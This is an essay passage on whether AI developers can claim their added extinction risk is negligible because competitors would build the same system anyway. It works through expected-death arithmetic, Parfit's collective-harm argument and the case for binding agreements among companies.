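A developer might argue that its own added risk is negligible because a competitor would build the same system anyway. Suppose the system has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and a competitor is 95% likely to build it if this developer doesn't. By going ahead, the developer adds only 5% of that risk, or 0.005 percentage points. This assumes that two such systems are no more dangerous than one.

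The same reasoning applies to people who try to reduce the risk. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* says that if someone equally good would otherwise do a safety researcher's job, the researcher's contribution is zero, however important the work. A developer that uses this argument to claim less responsibility for the danger should also take less credit for safety research that others would have done.

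The argument is stronger if the developer is more careful than its competitor. If its version had only a 0.08% chance of killing everyone, and building it kept the competitor out, the total risk would fall from 0.095% to 0.08%. Going ahead would save 1.2 million lives in expectation. But if the competitor built its version too, the risk would probably rise.

Even on the developer's own reasoning, a 95% chance of replacement doesn't make its added risk negligible. That risk is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, which amounts to 400,000 expected deaths. It is below Buffon's cutoff, but to bring it below one in a million, the developer would have to be more than 99.9% sure that a competitor would build an equally dangerous system. It would also have to be sure that the competitor wouldn't take longer, since a delay gives other people time to make the technology safer.

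Critics can reject the argument even if replacement is certain. Derek Parfit, whom Kosonen quotes, wrote that "even if an act harms no one, this act may be wrong" because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose five companies are each ready to build the system, and each correctly believes that the others would build it anyway. No single company's choice adds to the risk, but together the five expose everyone to a 0.1% chance of death, or eight million expected deaths. The risk would disappear if all five stopped.

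Someone who cares only about the effects of each choice can accept this and still say that no single company makes a difference. They should then want an agreement that binds all five companies. A developer that sincerely believed its competitors left it no choice would have a strong reason to support such an agreement, and opposing one would cast doubt on its excuse.

A government that can stop all five companies is deciding whether to accept the full 0.1% risk. It shouldn't dismiss that risk because each company claims to add a negligible amount, just as it shouldn't conclude that the total risk is zero because each model's risk was rated "low".
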